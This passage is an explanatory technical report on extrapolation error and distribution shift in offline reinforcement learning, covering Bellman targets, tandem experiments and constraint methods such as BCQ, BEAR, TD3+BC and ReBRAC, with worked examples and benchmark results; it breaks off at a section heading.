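# Extrapolation error and distribution shift in offline reinforcement learning

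## Learning to act from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is machine learning for sequences of decisions. A program (the agent) observes a situation, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and lands in a new situation. Training adjusts how the agent chooses actions to increase its total reward. The agent usually learns by trial and error, and usually in a simulator, where mistakes waste only computing time. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent trains only on a fixed dataset of past interaction and doesn't act until training is over. Older papers call this batch reinforcement learning. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, preferred "offline" because "batch" can also describe a learner that collects a new batch of data after each update.

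An offline learner tends to overestimate the value of actions that are missing from its data, and then to choose them when deployed. This is a serious handicap, which raises the question of why anyone would use offline learning.

Researchers train agents on fixed datasets mostly because people are part of the environment. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as examples. Nobody has an accurate simulator of a patient or a student, so an agent could only experiment on real ones, and it would make its worst decisions early, when it knows least. Records of normal operations already exist, and using them doesn't change how anyone is treated or taught. Levine and colleagues add that clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient, and that using a partially trained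 one is out of the question.

Robots can learn by practising, but a home cooking robot would need an enormous amount of practice for every dish in every kind of kitchen. With offline learning, it could reuse all the data it has recorded. In an example from Levine and colleagues, a robot with data on an onion-and-meat soup and a carrot-and-cucumber soup might manage an onion-and-carrot soup without any new practice. They also describe QT-Opt, a 2018 system that learned to grasp objects from camera images using about 500,000 logged attempts. It worked, but further practice on the real robots improved it considerably.

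### States, rewards and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines by five parts. A *state* $s$ describes the situation at one moment, such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints. An *action* $a$ is something the agent can do in that state. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state $s'$ based only on the current state and action. A *reward* $r$ is a number the agent receives at each step. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

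A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for acting: it assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. Run a policy from some starting state and you get a trajectory, a sequence of states, actions and rewards. Its *return* is the discounted total

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. Rewards much more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps away add little to it, so the effective horizon is roughly ten steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and a hundred for $\gamma = 0.99$. The goal is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

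### The Q-function and the Bellman target

The *Q-function*, or critic, $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a given policy afterwards. If you know the Q-function of the best policy, you can act well without planning ahead by taking the action with the highest value in each state.

How do you learn it? The value of an action has to equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads. If the agent will act as well as possible from there on, that gives the *Bellman target*:

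$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $a'$ ranges over the actions available in the next state. (To evaluate a particular policy instead of the best one, the maximum is replaced with the average over the actions that policy would take.) Learning moves $Q(s,a)$ towards this target, which itself contains a value estimate. This use of one estimate to train another is called *bootstrapping*, and nearly all the problems described later arise through it.

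A small example with $\gamma = 0.9$. A robot stands at a storeroom door with a parcel. It can drop the parcel there for a reward of 2, which ends the episode, or carry it in to the shelves for a reward of 0. At the shelves it can leave the parcel on the floor (reward 1) or lift it onto a shelf (reward 5), and either ends the episode. The dataset holds three runs. In one the robot drops the parcel at the door. In another it carries the parcel in and leaves it on the floor. The last run starts at the shelves and ends with the parcel on the shelf. Set every estimate to zero and go through the data twice, computing the targets on each pass from the estimates of the pass before:

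| Recorded step | Reward | Value after pass 1 | Value after pass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door: drop | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Door: carry in | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |
| Shelves: leave on floor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shelves: lift onto shelf | 5 | 5 | 5 |

After one pass, dropping the parcel at the door looks best. After two, the value of 5 has propagated back one step, and carrying the parcel in is worth 4.5. No recorded run goes from the door to the shelf, and the best run that starts at the door earned 2. The learner has combined pieces of two trajectories into a better path from the door than either contains. This is called *stitching*, and it is a large part of the appeal of learning values.

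A lookup table is enough for four recorded steps. It doesn't work for camera images or joint angles, because the agent almost never meets exactly the same state twice, so each pass becomes a regression problem. The algorithm freezes the current Q-function, computes the target for every transition in the dataset, fits a new Q-function to those targets by least squares, and repeats. This is *fitted Q-iteration*, which Ernst and colleagues and Riedmiller developed in papers published in 2005. Most methods in this field descend from this pre-deep-learning method. The original Q-learning of Watkins and Dayan (1992) takes a single small step towards the target at each update. Deep versions fall between the two, taking many small steps on stored data while collecting more. In principle, any of these methods can be made offline by training it only on data collected beforehand.

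The repetition should converge because, for a fixed policy, each exact pass multiplies the largest error in the Q-function by at most $\gamma$, as Jiang and Xie explain. With $\gamma = 0.9$, about 22 passes cut that error to a tenth. But each pass must be exact for every state and every action, and a fixed dataset rarely has them all.

### What is in the data, and how researchers keep score

An offline dataset consists of transitions, each recording a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The *behaviour policy* is whatever produced the actions. It is often unknown, and often a mixture, as when a hospital's records reflect the decisions of many doctors. Data can also come from website users, people operating robots by remote control, hand-written controllers, and earlier learning agents that were still performing poorly. Human demonstrations tend to be few and narrow. A hand-written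 controller may choose actions based on earlier states as well as the current one, which causes problems for methods that need to know how probable each logged action was.

This report refers often to three families of benchmark. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) pairs simulated tasks (running, maze navigation, robot hands, kitchen chores, driving) with datasets from all of these kinds of source except real user logs, typically of about a million steps. *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) introduced ExORL, whose datasets come from agents that explored without any reward, with the rewards for a particular task added afterwards. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) has longer and harder tasks in which an agent must reach a given goal, plus 410 single-goal versions for ordinary offline learning. Recent work such as *Offline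 Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses those versions as its main test. In all three families, the simulator is officially used after data collection only to test a policy, though how much tuning is done against it is contentious.

OGBench reports the percentage of attempts that reach the goal. D4RL uses a *normalized score*:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

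A score of 0 means a policy does as well as random actions, and 100 means it does as well as a reference expert. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the reference returns are −280.18 for random actions and 12,135 for the expert, according to *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A policy with a return of 5,000 therefore scores $100 \times 5280.18 / 12415.18$, or about 42.5. Scores can go above 100 or below 0.

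The same score can reflect different levels of competence on different tasks, because the expert score used for comparison is set differently. For the running tasks, it comes from an agent that learned online. For the simple mazes, it comes from the hand-written controller that collected the data, which may not be optimal. For the mazes with a four-legged robot, it is an estimate of the maximum possible score.

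### Copying, valuing and choosing

*Behaviour cloning* learns a policy without estimating values. It uses supervised learning to predict the action that the behaviour policy took in a given state. It needs no rewards or bootstrapping, and it is the baseline that any more sophisticated method ought to beat.

The more obvious of behavior cloning's two weaknesses is that it copies bad actions along with good ones. In the storeroom example, a clone would drop the parcel at the door half the time. When it did carry the parcel in, it would leave it on the floor half the time. Its average return would be 2.35, when 4.5 was available.

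The less obvious weakness is that a clone's errors can compound, even when every action in the data is optimal. Suppose the clone errs in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states that resemble its training data. Sooner or later an error takes it to a state the data do not cover, where its error rate could be anything, and it may never return to familiar states. Levine and colleagues use a result of Ross and colleagues (2011) to show that the number of mistakes over $H$ steps can then grow as $H^2\epsilon$. If the learner can instead run its own policy and get the right answers for the states it reaches, the number grows as $H\epsilon$. For a 1% error rate over 100 steps, ignoring a constant, the clone could make a hundred mistakes, one at every step, where the other learner would make one. These are worst cases, and many clones perform well. But this is a simple example of *distribution shift*,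 the mismatch between the states and actions in the dataset and those the learned policy encounters and chooses, which can affect any method that learns from a fixed dataset.

Value learning addresses the first weakness by using the rewards. However, a Q-function only scores actions, so a second step, *policy extraction*, is needed to choose one. With two actions, this only requires comparing two numbers. For a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom, the possible actions can't be listed and compared, so the usual approach trains a second network, the actor, to output actions that the Q-function, or critic, scores highly. Another approach imitates the dataset's actions but gives more weight to those with higher values. Value learning and policy extraction are worth distinguishing because a good Q-function can still yield a poor policy if the extraction is bad.

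### Why offline mistakes stay

At the shelves, the storeroom robot can now also throw the parcel at the top shelf. No run in the dataset contains a throw, and the true reward for throwing is −10. A neural network produces a number for any input, including a throw, and in this example it produces 8.

The maximum in the Bellman target selects that 8, so the target for carrying the parcel in is now 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 instead of 4.5. If the robot were learning online, this error would hardly matter. The robot would go in, throw the parcel, and receive −10. That transition would join the data, and the next regression would lower the estimate. An online agent corrects its overestimates because it tries the actions it overrates.

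In offline training, the dataset contains no throws and none will be added, so the estimate of 8 is never corrected. The 7.2 spreads back to the states that lead to the door, and the final policy throws the parcel. Levine and colleagues describe such errors as accumulating with each training iteration and leading to arbitrarily poor final results. The error in the throw's value is an *extrapolation error*, which is an error in the estimated value of a state-action pair that the dataset lacks or barely covers.

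A learner that only copies the behaviour policy can never do better than that policy. To improve, it must estimate what would happen if it acted in some way differently from the data. Some of these outcomes can't be estimated from the data at all. If no trajectory comes near the high-reward regions, for example, no algorithm can reliably find them.

Researchers have proposed five main remedies for extrapolation error. One constrains the learned policy to stay close to the behaviour policy, so that the critic seldom has to evaluate unfamiliar actions. Another, *pessimism*, estimates values low wherever the data give little support. *In-sample learning* keeps the maximum but takes it only over actions in the dataset, so the estimated values of unseen actions never enter a target. A fourth approach drops the Bellman target and imitates the better behaviour in the data, either by cloning only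 the highest-return trajectories or by training a policy to predict the action from the state and the return that followed. The last, which Yarats and colleagues advocate, keeps the algorithm unchanged and collects broader data, so that the dataset already includes actions that would otherwise be unfamiliar.

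## Why unseen actions are overvalued

The estimate of 8 for throwing the parcel was arbitrary. With different starting weights, the network might have output −3, or something close to the true −10. Even if the network underestimates unseen actions as often as it overestimates them, Q-learning uses the maximum estimate in its training targets, which excludes most of the underestimates and biases the targets upward.

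### How one bad estimate spreads

To compute the Bellman target for a recorded transition that ends in state $s'$, the algorithm evaluates the Q-function at $s'$ for every available action, including actions that nobody took in that state. (In an actor-critic method, the actor searches for the highest-scoring action instead, with much the same effect.) The regression step then corrects the Q-function only at recorded state-action pairs.

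The network's output for an unseen action depends partly on where the action lies. Actions between recorded ones are the easier case. Beyond the recorded range, according to *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), networks built from the common rectified linear units (ReLUs) tend to continue in a straight line, so values that were rising at the edge of the data keep rising past it. The researchers trained critics on D4RL datasets, using only recorded actions, and then searched for the action that each critic scored highest. On a dataset from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the average recorded action had 0.62 of the maximum possible size, and the average highest-scoring action had 0.95. On a robot-hand dataset and two maze datasets, the recorded actions averaged 0.81 to 0.84 and the highest-scoring ones 0.98 or 0.99. These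 critics gave their top scores to running the motors at nearly full power, which the data hardly ever showed. Layer normalization, a popular fix for runaway values, rescales the network's internal activations and so bounds its output. It lowered the average highest-scoring action on Hopper by only 0.01 and left the other averages unchanged.

Taking the maximum over actions can produce overestimates even when the critic's errors average zero. Suppose that nine unseen actions in some state all have a true value of 0, and that the critic's errors on them are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The estimates are correct on average, but the target uses the highest of the nine, which has an expected value of about 1.49. With a hundred such actions, it would be about 2.5. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, notes that ordinary online Q-learning has this problem too,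 because maximization selects optimistic errors. Offline learning has the added problem that the selected action may not appear in the data at all.

Bootstrapping then carries the excess backward. Imagine a state that leads back to itself with a reward of 0, so that its true value is 0, and suppose the maximum overshoots by $\epsilon$ at every backup. If the error after $k$ backups is $e_k$, then

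$$e_{k+1} = \gamma(e_k + \epsilon), \qquad \text{which settles at} \qquad e = \frac{\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the error is 0.099 after one backup and about 6.3 after a hundred, and it converges to 9.9, which is 99 times the original overshoot. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it would converge to 0.9.

This calculation is optimistic because it keeps the overshoot at a fixed size. A network usually raises its estimates for similar actions together, so the overshoot can grow along with the values. If the best unseen action always scores 2% higher than the best recorded one, each backup multiplies a positive estimate by 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098. The estimate then doubles about every 71 backups and never converges.

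### Three sources of error

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, gave extrapolation error its name and attributed it to three related causes.

*Absent data* is the case of the throw. If the dataset has nothing near a state-action pair, its estimate can be arbitrarily bad.

*Model bias* arises when outcomes are partly random, because the learner averages over the next states in the dataset, and their frequencies differ from the true probabilities. If lifting a parcel onto the shelf fails half the time, but the only recorded attempt succeeded, the learner will value lifting as though it always worked.

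*Training mismatch* can occur even with plenty of data. The regression weights each state-action pair by how often it appears in the dataset, so the critic fits common pairs more closely than rare ones. A learned policy that often selects rare actions therefore relies on the critic's least accurate estimates. Giving those actions more weight in the loss helps only if the dataset contains them.

For a lookup table, Fujimoto and colleagues could write the error down exactly. Let $Q^\pi$ be the true Q-function of a policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi_B$ the one that a learner computes from the dataset $B$. Let $p_M(s'|s,a)$ be the true probability of each next state and $p_B(s'|s,a)$ its frequency in the data. If a pair is missing from the data, the learner never updates its table entry, which has the same effect as an action that ends the episode with a reward equal to the entry's initial value. The error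 $\epsilon(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi_B(s,a)$ then satisfies

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \big(p_M(s'|s,a) - p_B(s'|s,a)\big)\Big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\,Q^\pi_B(s',a')\Big) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p_M(s'|s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\,\epsilon(s',a')$$

The first sum is new error, which appears wherever the data don't accurately reflect what an action leads to. The second is old error, inherited from the following states and discounted once. In the storeroom, a policy that carries the parcel in and throws it has an error of −10 − 8 = −18 at the shelves. (Overestimates give negative errors because the formula subtracts the estimate from the true value.) The data include carrying the parcel in, which always leads to the shelves, so this action adds no new error. It inherits an error of 0.9 × −18 = −16.2, which is the true value of −9 minus the estimate of 7.2.

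The evaluation of a policy is exact for all reward functions only if the transition probabilities in the data match the true ones everywhere the policy goes. This could take infinitely many samples in a random environment, but in a deterministic one a single example of each transition is enough. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic problem, a policy's error is zero for all reward functions if and only if, in every state it visits, the policy takes only actions recorded in that state. Such a policy exists as long as the starting state is in the data and every recorded transition leads to another recorded state or to the end of an episode. It can also combine parts of different recorded trajectories, like the storeroom path from the door to the shelf.

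*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) adds a term to the recursion for the difference between the learned policy and the best one. This makes the policy's role explicit, but the error is now the gap between the best policy's true value and the learned policy's estimated value, so it includes the value lost by choosing worse actions as well as mistakes in estimation.

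The theorem is about getting values right, but a policy with exactly known values can still be mediocre. Some unseen actions are better than any in the data. *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore argues that methods that avoid generalization entirely are too conservative, particularly when the dataset lacks the best actions. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) proposes a way to sort unseen actions into beneficial and detrimental, and supports it by reporting that the "beneficial" ones have higher estimated Q-values across 10,000 sampled states. This is weak evidence because extrapolation error corrupts the critic's Q-values for unseen actions.

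### Good data, bad policies

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by training Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a standard actor-critic algorithm, on three sets of a million Hopper transitions. In each case, one agent collected the data, and a second agent with its own random starting weights learned from that data and acted only in tests.

| Experiment | Source of the data | Result for the second agent |
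|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | The entire training run of a DDPG agent, with a lot of random noise in its actions to add variety | Very unstable value estimates and poor performance |
| Concurrent | A DDPG agent still in training, with less noise; both agents learn from the same buffer as it fills | A large gap behind the first agent in every trial; diverging value estimates |
| Imitation | A fully trained DDPG agent acting as the expert | A quick drift to actions the expert would not take; rapidly diverging values; failure to learn |

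The second agent did much worse than the first in all three experiments. The concurrent result surprised people most, because both agents used the same algorithm on the same data and differed only in their starting weights and in which one acted. The first agent kept trying the actions it overestimated, but it had no reason to try the different actions that the second agent overestimated.

In the imitation task, behaviour cloning did best of all the methods tried, so the data contained what was needed to hop well. But the data had no examples of hopping badly, so nothing kept the critic's estimates for bad actions down. In two much smaller problems (swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm), DDPG learned successfully from 5,000 steps of random behaviour, because random actions were enough to cover those small spaces.

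*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) reports the same failure with a different algorithm and robot. Soft actor-critic trained on expert data from HalfCheetah had negative returns but enormous Q-values. Larger datasets should have fixed this if the cause were overfitting, but they didn't, because the added expert transitions were more examples of the same few actions.

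Kumar and colleagues called the problem *bootstrapping error* and described how it accumulates. Let $\zeta_k(s,a)$ be the distance between the estimate at iteration $k$ and the true optimal value, and let $\delta_k(s,a)$ be the error that iteration $k$ makes in fitting its own target. Then

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big]$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, if the fitting error were at most 0.1 everywhere, the bound would level off at 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, almost the same as in the loop above. But training reduces the fitting error only on recorded pairs. The error can be any size on unseen actions, and the maximum over $a'$ includes those actions.

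They also mapped the errors in a small grid. The goal was in the bottom-left corner, but the behaviour policy mostly walked from the top left to the bottom right, with a little random exploration. Ordinary Q-learning spread large errors from the barely visited squares into the well-visited ones. Much less error spread when the backups evaluated the behaviour policy instead, but the resulting values were for a policy that walks to the bottom right, away from the goal. In 2019, Fujimoto and colleagues proposed BCQ and Kumar and colleagues proposed BEAR, two algorithms that limit which actions can enter the target.

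### Is bootstrapping really to blame?

The name "bootstrapping error" suggests that a learner with sound targets would avoid the problem. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested this in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by turning the concurrent experiment into a general method. They borrowed the idea from a 1963 psychology experiment by Held and Hein, in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one whose movements controlled that input developed normal vision.

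In the *tandem* version, an active agent plays an Atari game and learns from it in the usual way. A passive agent with the same architecture but different starting weights trains on the same batches in the same order. The passive agent generally failed to learn properly, even though the same data were enough for the active agent to learn. After 100 million steps, the two agents' highest-valued actions differed in more than 75% of states on average across 57 games. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent greatly overestimated some values, and the overestimates kept growing.

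Ostrovski and colleagues then trained the passive agent on the active agent's targets, so it could not bootstrap from its own errors. It no longer overestimated values relative to the active agent, but it still played poorly in all but the easiest games, such as Pong.

A stricter version starts the two agents with identical weights. Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent normally, froze it, and had it generate data to train a copy of itself. The data initially matched the copy's own play, yet the copy rapidly got worse in all but the easiest games. This happened even when they replaced Q-learning with plain regression on the returns that followed each action, which uses no bootstrapping or maximum in its targets. The copy's predictions became accurate for the actions in the data, but its estimates for rarely taken actions went wrong, and a few overestimates were enough to ruin its play.

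A two-state example from Fujimoto and colleagues shows how accurate training can produce a bad policy. Choosing $a_1$ in state $s_0$ earns 1 and leads to $s_1$. Choosing $a_0$ in $s_1$ earns nothing and leads back to $s_0$. No other choice earns anything, so the best policy alternates between these two transitions, which are the only ones in the dataset. Kernel-based reinforcement learning, an older method that averages over recorded examples of the same action in similar states, correctly learns their values. With $\gamma = 0.9$, these are 5.26 for $a_1$ in $s_0$ and 4.74 for $a_0$ in $s_1$. But because the dataset has only one example of each action, the method also assigns $a_1$ a value of 5.26 in $s_1$. This is higher than 4.74, so the final policy always chooses $a_1$. The training targets were correct because they used only recorded actions, and the error arose when policy extraction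 took a maximum over all actions.

Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that a flexible network and data that cover too few actions together cause the failure, and that bootstrapping amplifies it. Most of their other results fit this explanation. The passive agent did better when the active agent took more random actions, but randomness in the game itself made no substantial difference, presumably because it added no new choices to the data. Extra training on the same batches made the passive agent worse. When the passive agent shared all but the last layer of the active agent's network and trained only its own last layer, it played about as well as the active agent.

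This is compatible with Kumar and colleagues' argument. Bootstrapping probably does explain the enormous Q-values on HalfCheetah, since regression on observed returns has no feedback loop that could make estimates keep growing. But it also means that correcting the targets is not enough, because the policy can still choose an overvalued action that never enters a target.

The tandem results also have limits. The passive agent usually trained on a window of the latest million transitions, and a larger window slowed its decline. Agarwal and colleagues reported strong offline results on Atari in 2020, and Ostrovski and colleagues think the difference is due to the far larger datasets used in that work. Ostrovski and colleagues also tested ordinary Q-learning agents without the remedies designed for offline use. They conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed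 data distribution unless the learner has strong explicit regularization.

### Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states

Distribution shift affects an offline learner both during training and at deployment. During training, every state in a Bellman target comes from the dataset, so only the action can be new. At deployment, the policy's actions determine which states come next, so it can reach states that are not in the dataset.

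Extrapolation error and distribution shift can occur separately. A behaviour clone can drift into unfamiliar states without ever evaluating an unseen action. A Q-learner whose dataset contains every state, but only some of the actions in each, can misjudge the missing actions even though no state is new to it. More often, as Ostrovski and colleagues describe, the two are linked, because a small error in the estimated values changes the agent's behaviour and leads it to states where its estimates are worse.

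*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tandem experiment with DreamerV3, which learns to predict how its environment responds and then trains its policy inside those predictions. Across 31 tasks in robot movement, manipulation and simple games, agents that learned offline generally did worse than the agents that had collected the data, but matched them in a few tasks. In a maze, Chen and colleagues counted how often each place on an agent's final route appeared in its training data. The median was 650 times for the active agent and 37 for its tandem partner. Once the partner left the familiar route, it predicted and acted badly, which took it even further from that route.

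A learned model also makes the two shifts harder to separate, because the policy can reach unfamiliar states during training, within the model's predictions. To measure how much of the tandem agent's underperformance was due to its model, Chen and colleagues gave it an exact copy of the active agent's model at every training step. The gap between the two agents almost vanished on one hopping task but remained large on a four-legged one, so a better model alone does not reliably fix the problem.

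Training on only the later, more skilled half of the active agent's data made the offline agent perform worse, which matches the imitation result on Hopper. The offline agent generally caught up with the active agent when 10% of its data came from its own policy. Ostrovski and colleagues had found a substantial improvement on Atari with 10–20%, and no remaining gap with 50%. Chen and colleagues got similar results to their fixed 10% with an average of 5.67%, by collecting new data only when the model's errors on test runs rose well above its errors on the training data. This method needs regular test runs in the real environment, which a strictly offline learner can't have.

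Correct values for unseen actions wouldn't by themselves prepare a policy for new situations. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, studied a simulated two-joint arm that trains with its shoulder in four positions, a quarter turn apart, and then has to work at any angle. They trained networks on values that were deliberately too low. When the errors were the same at all four positions, the arm still performed close to its best at new angles, even with errors ten times larger than the highest possible return. When the errors differed between positions, larger errors made performance at new angles worse.

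## Keeping the policy close to the data

Fujimoto and colleagues argued for ruling out unfamiliar actions both in the Bellman targets and in the final policy. Ideally, a learner would choose actions that have high values and lead to familiar states, but it can't reliably estimate either property away from the data. It should therefore first exclude actions that are far from the data, then maximize value among those that remain.

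For a lookup table, this takes one change to Q-learning, which is to restrict the maximum in the target to the actions recorded in state $s'$. At the shelves, the storeroom robot then compares only leaving the parcel on the floor with lifting it, and the estimate of 8 for throwing never enters a target. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic problem whose recorded transitions never lead outside the data, the modified algorithm converges to the best policy that uses only recorded actions. That policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from every state in the data.

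### BCQ: propose, adjust, pick

Where states almost never recur, each has a single recorded action, which leaves nothing to choose between. Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), the deep version that Fujimoto and colleagues built, learns which actions are plausible in a state and chooses among those:

1. A generative model (a variational autoencoder that learns to reproduce the dataset's actions) proposes $n$ actions for the current state.
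2. A second network shifts each proposal by at most $\Phi$ in whatever direction raises its estimated value.
3. The critic scores the adjusted actions, and the policy takes the best one.

The Bellman target uses the same procedure in the next state. BCQ also trains two critics and gives more weight to the lower of their estimates, which reduces the value assigned to actions on which the critics disagree.

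Suppose an action is a motor command between −1 and 1, and the model proposes −0.1, 0.2 and 0.35. With $\Phi = 0.05$, the policy can't choose any action above 0.40, even if the critic wrongly gives full power the highest score.

With $n = 1$ and $\Phi = 0$, the policy takes whatever action the model generates, which is behaviour cloning. As $n$ grows and $\Phi$ approaches the full width of the action range, the policy searches over every action, as in ordinary Q-learning. Between these extremes, a larger $n$ lets the policy choose rarer actions. An action that the model generates 5% of the time has a 40% chance of appearing among 10 samples and a 99.4% chance among 100.

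Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on the three kinds of dataset on which DDPG had failed. BCQ's value estimates were stable, and its policy always matched or beat the one that collected the data. They also tried a set of 100,000 noisy demonstrations from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. BCQ did much better than this demonstrator, while behaviour cloning and standard deep reinforcement learning did poorly. Cloning beat BCQ only on clean expert data. The noise may have helped BCQ by giving the critic examples of bad actions.

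### Matching probabilities or staying within the support

Kumar and colleagues objected that BCQ in effect keeps the policy's action probabilities close to those of the behaviour policy, a stricter constraint than safety requires. Suppose the behaviour policy, at the shelves, leaves the parcel on the floor 95% of the time (reward 1) and lifts it onto a shelf 5% of the time (reward 5). An exact copy of this policy would earn 1.2 on average.

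A *distribution constraint* limits how far the learned policy's probabilities can move from the behaviour policy's. A common measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of the learned policy's probabilities to the behaviour policy's. With a limit of 0.5, the robot could lift the parcel at most 38% of the time and would earn about 2.5. A *support constraint* rules out only actions that the behaviour policy takes with probability below a threshold $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the robot could lift the parcel every time and earn 5, but still couldn't throw it. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the constraint would rule out lifting too.

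Kumar and colleagues describe this trade-off with a bound. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the constraint allows, and $\delta$ a bound on the error in fitting each target. The expected gap between the learned policy's value and the optimal value is eventually at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, C(\Pi)\, \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_\pi[\delta(s,a)]\Big] + \frac{\alpha(\Pi)}{1-\gamma}$$

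Here $\mu$ is the distribution of the data. $C(\Pi)$ measures how far the allowed policies can stray from the states in the data. It is 1 if only the behaviour policy is allowed, and it can be infinite if some allowed policy visits states that the data lack. $\alpha(\Pi)$ is the most that a single backup can lose because the constraint excludes better actions. Loosening the constraint raises $C$ and lowers $\alpha$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first term is multiplied by 9,900 and the second by 100, so in the worst case a fitting error reduces performance far more than a loss of the same size from excluded actions.

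In the grid where the behaviour policy mostly moved away from the goal, a support constraint confined the large errors to the rarely visited squares, and following the resulting values still led to the goal.

Their algorithm, BEAR, only approximates a support constraint. It limits the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that can be estimated from samples. They found that with only a few samples, this distance depends mostly on which actions the behaviour policy takes and much less on how often it takes them. On data from partly trained policies, BEAR consistently beat BCQ, whose scores often tracked those of behaviour cloning. BCQ also did poorly on random data, where ordinary actor-critic learning often did well because no action was unfamiliar. When Kumar and colleagues replaced MMD with KL divergence, performance on the medium-quality data fell, even after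 they tuned the KL version by hand. BEAR's performance sometimes declined over long training runs.

The two papers' disagreement about BCQ may be partly due to its settings. BCQ takes the best of $n$ proposals, so with 100 of them the storeroom robot would lift the parcel 99.4% of the time, much as it would under a support constraint. The choice of distance measure may also matter less than the BEAR results suggest. In 2019, Wu and colleagues compared KL divergence, MMD and Wasserstein distance within one framework, behaviour-regularized actor-critic (BRAC), which can penalize distance from the data in the actor's objective, the critic's target, or both. None of the measures had a consistent advantage.

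### A single extra term

If the measure hardly matters, the simplest one will do. In 2021, Fujimoto and Gu added a squared distance to the actor's objective in TD3, a standard online algorithm, and left the critic's target alone. The resulting method, TD3+BC, trains the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[Q(s,\pi(s)) - \alpha\,(\pi(s)-a)^2\Big]$$

where $a$ is the action recorded in state $s$. If the estimated value rises with slope $g$ as the action moves away from the recorded one, the policy settles at a distance of $g/2\alpha$. With a slope of 1, that is 0.5 for $\alpha = 1$ and 0.05 for $\alpha = 10$. The same $\alpha$ would be a much weaker constraint on a task with larger Q-values, so TD3+BC rescales the values first.

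*Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) introduced ReBRAC, which adds several design choices from later work to TD3+BC. ReBRAC uses three hidden layers instead of two, layer normalization in the critic, larger batches for the running tasks, and a discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.99 for the ant mazes, where a four-legged robot has to reach a goal. It also adds a separately weighted penalty to the critic's target.

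With the same tuning procedure for both methods, ReBRAC averaged 81.2 on D4RL's running tasks, compared with 70.3 for TD3+BC. It scored 76.8 against 28.7 on the ant mazes, and 58.6 against 49.9 on the robot-hand tasks. Tarasov and colleagues then removed one component at a time:

| Version | Average score on all three families |
|---|---|
| Full ReBRAC | 72.2 |
| One shared strength for both penalties | 71.6 |
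| No critic penalty | 71.5 |
| No extra layers | 61.9 |
| No layer normalization | 38.0 |
| No actor penalty | 11.4 |
| TD3+BC, tuned | 58.3 |

The actor's penalty is essential, since the algorithm fails on most tasks without it. But TD3+BC already had that penalty, and the new critic penalty adds less than a point. Most of the improvement came from changes unrelated to either penalty. On the ant mazes, lowering the discount factor from 0.999 back to 0.99 cut the score from 75.3 to 21.0. The discount factor matters there because the robot earns its reward only at the goal, and a reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value at 0.999 but only 0.7% at 0.99. No single change was enough, since TD3+BC with any one of them scored at most 44.1 on these mazes.

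Layer normalization hardly changed which actions the critic scored highest in the experiments described earlier, yet removing it nearly halves ReBRAC's score. These results are compatible if normalization keeps the values from diverging while the actor's penalty keeps the policy from choosing the extreme actions that the critic scores highest.

### When several different actions are good

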